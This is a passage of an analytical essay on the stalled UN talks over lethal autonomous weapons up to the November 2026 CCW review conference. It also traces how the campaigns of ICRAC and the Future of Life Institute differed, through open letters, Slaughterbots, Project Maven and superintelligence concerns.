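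### The review conference of November 2026

In Geneva the expert group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising since 2024. The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The phrase combines "judgment", the word American diplomats preferred, with the campaigners' "control", but leaves out "meaningful". In den Bosch told ThePrint in March 2026 that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty, and that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on.

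The 128 parties nevertheless agreed on a text in September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. But Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, would decide what to do with the text.

That conference had trouble finding a chair. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, thought this unsurprising, since some states had used procedural objections to prevent real debate at earlier meetings. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually presided. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) lists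 the European Union and civil-society groups among the observers Russia objected to. Delegates lost some formal sessions and continued informally.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The United States wanted further work by consensus towards a non-binding instrument. Russia's foreign ministry called it premature to develop any restrictions or prohibitions. The European Union asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) puts the number of countries behind binding rules at around 100, close to the coalition's count of 98, and names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents.

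Talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of argument over a few words. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years but did not say whether it would be legally binding. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He expected the work to follow the two-tier approach, which separates weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use under regulation.

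The new verb, "elaborate", is less of a defeat than it sounds, because the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime had the same verb in its mandate. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a treaty. The parties in Geneva have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but they could finish in 2028 with a code of conduct rather than a treaty.

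Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement but spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it disappointing, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected that states had settled for more talk. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome "could have been much worse".

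Thöni was judging the result against a week in which Russia had refused even to adopt the agenda, and by that standard he got a lot. The campaigners were judging it against the 2023 appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The conference failed that test because states had not even agreed to start negotiations.

### Why there is still no treaty

The consensus rule is the immediate reason there is no treaty. Seventy of the Convention's 128 parties were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, so under majority voting negotiations would probably have begun in November 2026. But the rule is not a full explanation, because a state still needs a reason to use its veto, and the Convention's parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 under the same practice.

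Military interest is an obvious possible explanation for the resistance. The governments that resisted most strongly in November are large arms producers, and AP's report describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing such weapons. By Automated Decision Research's count, Russia spoke more often than any other country in the expert group's March 2026 session, and the United States was among the five that spoke ten times or more.

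Yet governments interested in the technology do not always oppose a treaty. Stop Killer Robots noted that some of the states behind Brazil's paper of November 2025 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Of the 26 countries most active in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument and eight did not. The main opponents seem to differ in that they expect to gain more from the weapons than from rules that would also restrain their rivals.

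According to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, opponents of the 2023 resolution argued in the First Committee that states only need to apply existing law faithfully and that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators. This is close to Arkin's argument, and a government could hold it sincerely. But it supports careful rules about which weapons perform well enough at least as much as no new rules.

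Current wars have made agreement harder, but they did not cause the opposition, since Russia and the United States were already resisting binding rules in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, armed forces have seen what drones can do, and governments near Russia have grown wary of giving up weapons. While In den Bosch's talks were under way, several European states were leaving the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

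Sources disagree about how far armies already use autonomous weapons. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* (2021) pointed to a UN report on munitions in Libya programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cites growing reports of battlefield use, but experts consulted for a report in Al-Monitor (2026) knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. These statements can all be true, because an operator may still pick the target for a drone that is able to choose its own, and an outsider looking at the wreckage usually can't tell whether the drone or the operator chose. The same difficulty would make a treaty hard to verify, which gives a suspicious government another reason not to sign.

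Disputed definitions explain less of the failure to agree on a treaty than they once did. By September 2026 all the parties had accepted a text about systems that identify, select and engage targets, but they still disagree about how much human control is enough. In November the argument in the last hours was about whether to "negotiate", which a better definition would not have settled. The most likely reason there is no treaty is that a few powerful states expect to benefit from these weapons and belong to a forum where any one of them can block the others.

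### Negotiating outside the Convention

Before the 2021 conference, Article 36 had said that states should begin negotiations independently if the Convention did not move directly to them. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* argued in 2024 for a forum that is open to all states and that no single state can block. Farge reports that after the 2026 conference, some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider a process outside the present framework.

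One argument for moving the talks outside the Convention is that the landmine treaty came about this way. Willing states could start from an existing draft and write strong rules without needing Russia's consent to each clause, and countries outside the Convention could help. Waiting until 2028 gives armed forces two more years to buy and deploy weapons they will be reluctant to give up.

However, a treaty written only by willing states would not bind the main producers, and some supporters might not join it either. The 47 states that signed Brazil's updated statement in September 2026 spoke of negotiations "within the CCW", and those with military interests may want their rivals to take part. Guterres and Spoljaric argued in August that the review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported.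 Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty have also weakened it as a precedent, because they show how governments may behave when a hostile neighbour never joined.

States may be able to avoid the veto while staying within the Convention. In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority of at least 65 agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. The 70 parties that want negotiations would be enough, but some may not be willing to force them on Washington and Moscow, and the conference would still have to settle how it takes decisions. The mandate agreed in November makes an early attempt less likely, since cautious supporters can now argue for giving the Convention its two years.

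### The rest of the 2009 programme

ICRAC's founders also proposed limits on remotely operated weapons, but those proposals have made no progress in these talks, which cover only autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones have meanwhile become a central weapon in Ukraine, so armed forces would give up far more by accepting such limits now than in 2009.

The General Assembly came closer to the founders' concern about nuclear arms in 2025, when it adopted a resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United Nations recorded France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among those against, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on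 Military Use of AI* adds the United States, so the opponents included several nuclear-armed states. The founders had wanted a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. The resolution would allow a nuclear-armed underwater drone launched on a president's order, which the founders' ban would prohibit.

The First Committee deals with space weapons in a separate set of resolutions, which are not about autonomy. In October 2025 Russia submitted one titled "No first placement of weapons in outer space", according to the United Nations transcript of the session. A general rule against weapons in orbit would cover most of what ICRAC meant by robot weapons in space, since hardly any of them would have a crew. But a pledge not to place weapons first still allows a state to place them after another state has done so, and ICRAC's founders had asked for a ban on development and use.

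## 2015 to 2026: ICRAC and the Future of Life Institute

While ICRAC's members argued in Geneva about levels of human control, the richer and more famous Future of Life Institute (the Institute) took up the same cause. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded it in 2014. The Institute works to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and focuses on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2018) reported that its board included Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, a philosopher, had written the best-known book on how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might escape human control.

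The Institute's research priorities of January 2015 covered autonomous weapons and how to keep meaningful human control over them, according to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*. On 28 July 2015 the Institute published an open letter calling for a ban. AI researchers Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. GBH (2015) credited Russell with the idea.

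Humanitarian campaigners had approached Russell, the man behind the letter, before the Institute existed. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support for a new campaign against killer robots.

### Letters, a pledge and a film

ICRAC had collected scientists' signatures before the Future of Life Institute released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). In October 2013, Sharkey announced the result in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*. The Institute later hosted *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which Walsh helped to organise, and launched the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Two months before the pledge, ICRAC published its *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*.

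| Date | Publisher | Signatures | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | ICRAC | 272 | A prohibition on developing and deploying autonomous weapons |
| July 2015 | The Institute | 34,378 by a later count | A ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" |
| August 2017 | The Institute, as host | 116 | That the Convention's parties find a way to protect everyone from these weapons |
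| May 2018 | ICRAC | 1,179 by 25 June | That Google leave Project Maven, give up military technology and support a ban |
| July 2018 | The Institute | 5,218 by a later count | Laws against the weapons; signatories also promise to have no part in them |

The first two totals are not quite comparable, because ICRAC wanted only experts and the Institute let anyone sign. But Russell counts 4,667 AI researchers among the signatories of the 2015 letter, about 17 times ICRAC's number. Stephen Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed the Institute's letter. ICRAC's list included a name specialists would know, Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, who also signed the 2017 letter.

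ICRAC's signatories based their case on the state of the science. They saw no clear evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge whether force was proportionate, and they worried about how one side's algorithms would interact with another's. The 2015 signatories wrote mainly about an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and terrorists, dictators and warlords would obtain them. They also feared a public backlash against AI. Neither superintelligence nor human extinction appears in the 2015 letter, the 2017 letter or the pledge.

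By 2018 the Institute had added a moral argument. Signatories of its pledge agreed that nobody should let a machine decide whether to take a human life. ICRAC's signatories had written something similar about violent force five years earlier.

Founders of AI and robotics companies asked for less in their 2017 letter than the accompanying press release from Walsh's university suggested. According to the release, they wanted a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that the letter's wording was more cautious. ICRAC still cited the letter to delegates that November as a sign that technology companies would welcome a ban.

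The Institute also paid for *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell conceived. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone that finds and kills chosen people. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell presented the film in Geneva in November 2017 at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during the expert group's first meeting (Cussins 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). Millions of people watched it online.

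### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage for human analysts. Google supplied software and engineers. More than 3,100 Google employees had protested by the time ICRAC published the academics' letter in mid-May 2018. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* names three people among the letter's writers: Asaro, Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who also belonged to ICRAC, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee.

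The Google letter covered much more than autonomous weapons. Maven left people to analyse the footage, but the letter objected to the targeted killings that the project might serve, even with a human pilot in control. It also warned that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. In the letter, ICRAC returned to the subject of remotely piloted drones, which its founders had criticised in 2009 but the coalition had then left out of its campaign.

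In early June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. On 7 June it published principles for its work on AI. Casilli, an early signatory, noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (2018) that Google promised not to develop AI weapons but said it would go on working with the military. Google had more or less met the first of the academics' demands and rejected the second. It met the third only in part, giving up the weapons but not endorsing a treaty.

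Casilli writes that the principles followed "our joint action", but the employees deserve most of the credit. They had protested earlier and in larger numbers than the academics, who had been campaigning for about three weeks. The employees were also hard for Google to replace, and about a dozen of them resigned.

In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, co-wrote the announcement. The pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so the new policy does not in itself break it. Google's own promise, also made in 2018, came under pressure from its staff, and the company could withdraw it without asking anybody. A state cannot leave a treaty so easily.

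ICRAC's letter probably influenced the Institute's pledge. The academics had asked Google to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use" of autonomous weapons. Two months later the pledge's signatories promised this in the same words, adding only "lethal". The Institute knew the text because it had publicised the letter in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in machine learning, and Walsh signed both documents.

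### Grants and staff

The Institute funded one of ICRAC's founders, Asaro, though not for work on weapons. In 2015 it awarded $7.1 million to 37 research teams, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Asaro's project, *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an AI system breaks the law or causes harm. His examples included shopping assistants and self-driving cars.

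A second grant, of $136,918, went to Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons at Arizona State University and Oxford. Her partner was Article 36, another founding member of the coalition. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) describes the work it funded. Roff and Moyes wrote a paper on meaningful human control for delegates to the Convention's 2016 meeting. Roff also built a database of 284 weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries, after the Red Cross asked for data on existing systems. She recorded about 20 variables for each weapon, including whether it could navigate, identify targets and fire. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving and finding targets by themselves, but few if any could set their own goals.

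Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded these grants out of concern about AI in general. Roff's grant was about 2% of the total, but it paid for work on the Geneva talks' central idea, which was still vague.

The two organisations now differ greatly in size. In 2015 nearly everyone at the Institute was a volunteer, but by November 2026 it had more than 35 full-time staff, including a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir. ICRAC has remained an association of experts, and the members who spoke for it at the UN in May 2025, Asaro and Matthew Breay Bolton, were both university teachers. Academics are free to take unpopular positions, but their teaching can clash with diplomatic conferences.

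### Swarms, dignity and superintelligence

Russell thinks the humanitarian campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on robots that hit civilians by accident. He told the Geneva meeting of 2015 that the greater danger was a weapon that hit the people its owner wanted to kill. A small drone needs only about three grams of explosive to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million such drones, and since none needs its own operator, one person could launch them all. An attacker could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Russell concludes that autonomous weapons will become cheap weapons of mass destruction and that governments should ban them out of self-interest, as Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after he was persuaded that such weapons would make the United States less safe.

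In the same period, ICRAC based its case on the laws of war, dignity and stability. The difference is partly one of emphasis. ICRAC's *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) also describes a swarm of hobby drones that attack anything with body heat, and predicts that autonomous weapons will spread easily to armed groups. But that swarm is an indiscriminate "moving minefield", whereas Russell is most afraid of weapons that discriminate very well.

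The two sets of reasons can lead to different policies, as a proposal discussed at Tegmark's house in late 2019 shows. Tegmark had invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including military experts and diplomats. When the discussion stalled, they considered a ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for such weapons. This would outlaw the small drones that make up a swarm but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. The ban would achieve most of what someone who mainly fears mass killing by swarms needs from a treaty. It would not address ICRAC's objection from dignity, because an autonomous tank could still select and kill a soldier. Russell calls such a deal better than nothing but far from ideal, because governments would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill.

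The two organisations were much further apart on superintelligence. The Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, nearly four times as many as the 2015 letter on weapons. In its 2017 memorandum, ICRAC put "super intelligence" among the science-fiction associations of the term AI and told delegates that techniques had not improved much since the 1980s and that progress was "spreading sideways rather than moving upwards".

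That description is now badly out of date, since the AI systems of 2026 can do many things that no system could in 2017. This weakens ICRAC's case only to a limited extent, because the argument from dignity still holds. The memorandum's prediction that machines would be unable to tell combatants from civilians "for the foreseeable future" is more open to challenge.

In November 2017, Sharkey told the expert group that it should concentrate on human control and "not artificial intelligence" (ICRAC, 2017). This advice was about what diplomats should discuss and does not commit him to any view on whether superintelligence is possible.

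Other ICRAC members had differing views. In comments quoted in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*, Asaro expected AI systems to be "largely indifferent to us" but able to do great harm if people designed them badly. Many people who worry about existential risk would say much the same. Suchman was more suspicious of such talk. *Unpriming the pump* (2018), her response to a UN briefing paper on AI, has "Remystifications of AI" in its subtitle.

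### Did the existential-risk groups help?

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter as "swelling the ranks" of the movement. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American, Asaro praised the letter because its signatories included so many of the people who knew most about AI. He compared it with the 1955 letter by Einstein and Bertrand Russell on nuclear weapons. Founders and advisers of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also signed the 2015 letter.

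The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018) argues, more practically, that such letters mattered because only a few national delegations in Geneva had technical experts in AI or robotics. It adds that "statements of alarm are not enough".

The opposite view is that all this pulled the debate towards science fiction. Solovyeva and Hynek's complaint about a vague threat lends some support to this view, though it covers far more than the Institute. According to Russell, after his presentation in Geneva in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

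The ambassador's forecast was poor. A Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, a small armed drone, earlier that year, and the UN later named it in its report on Libya. The humanitarian side had made a similar mistake. Russell recalls that around 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates were saying autonomous weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, while the Institute wrote "years, not decades" in its letter. The people worried about existential risk were more realistic on this point. Russell also reports that pictures from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced the Terminator in press illustrations, which brought the illustrations closer to weapons that somebody might build.

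The charge of distraction is stronger against the film's central scene, since nobody has yet released thousands of such drones on a city. But there is little sign that the film distracted the diplomats. The principles of 2019 and the draft text of 2026 are both largely about human responsibility and control, the subject that ICRAC and Article 36 had pressed on them. There is also little sign that the film persuaded the states that mattered most. Russell writes that his appeal to self-interest in 2015 made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. The existential-risk groups brought the cause publicity, prominent scientists and some useful research money, but they had no more success than ICRAC in persuading the governments that opposed a treaty.

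### The Institute at the 2026 review conference

By 2026 the Institute was working directly with governments. On 23 September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, along with the Red Cross, the UN Human Rights Office and The Elders, a group of former political leaders. ICRAC was not a sponsor. Ministers and officials at the forum called for negotiations to begin at the November conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Hehir said treaty negotiations were the clear next step because states had already agreed on a draft text.

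When the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, Tegmark gave up on the Convention. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the result an "empty agreement", blamed the consensus rule, and urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the UN General Assembly.

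Tegmark also said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians", using the film's title for real weapons. This claim goes further than the public evidence. Activists cited by ABC News were more cautious, saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely. Experts cited by Al-Monitor were more cautious still.

His advice to leave the Convention fits poorly with the Institute's own reasons for concern. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still establish that machines must not decide to kill people, as ICRAC argues on moral grounds, but it would do much less to stop the mass production of small armed drones.
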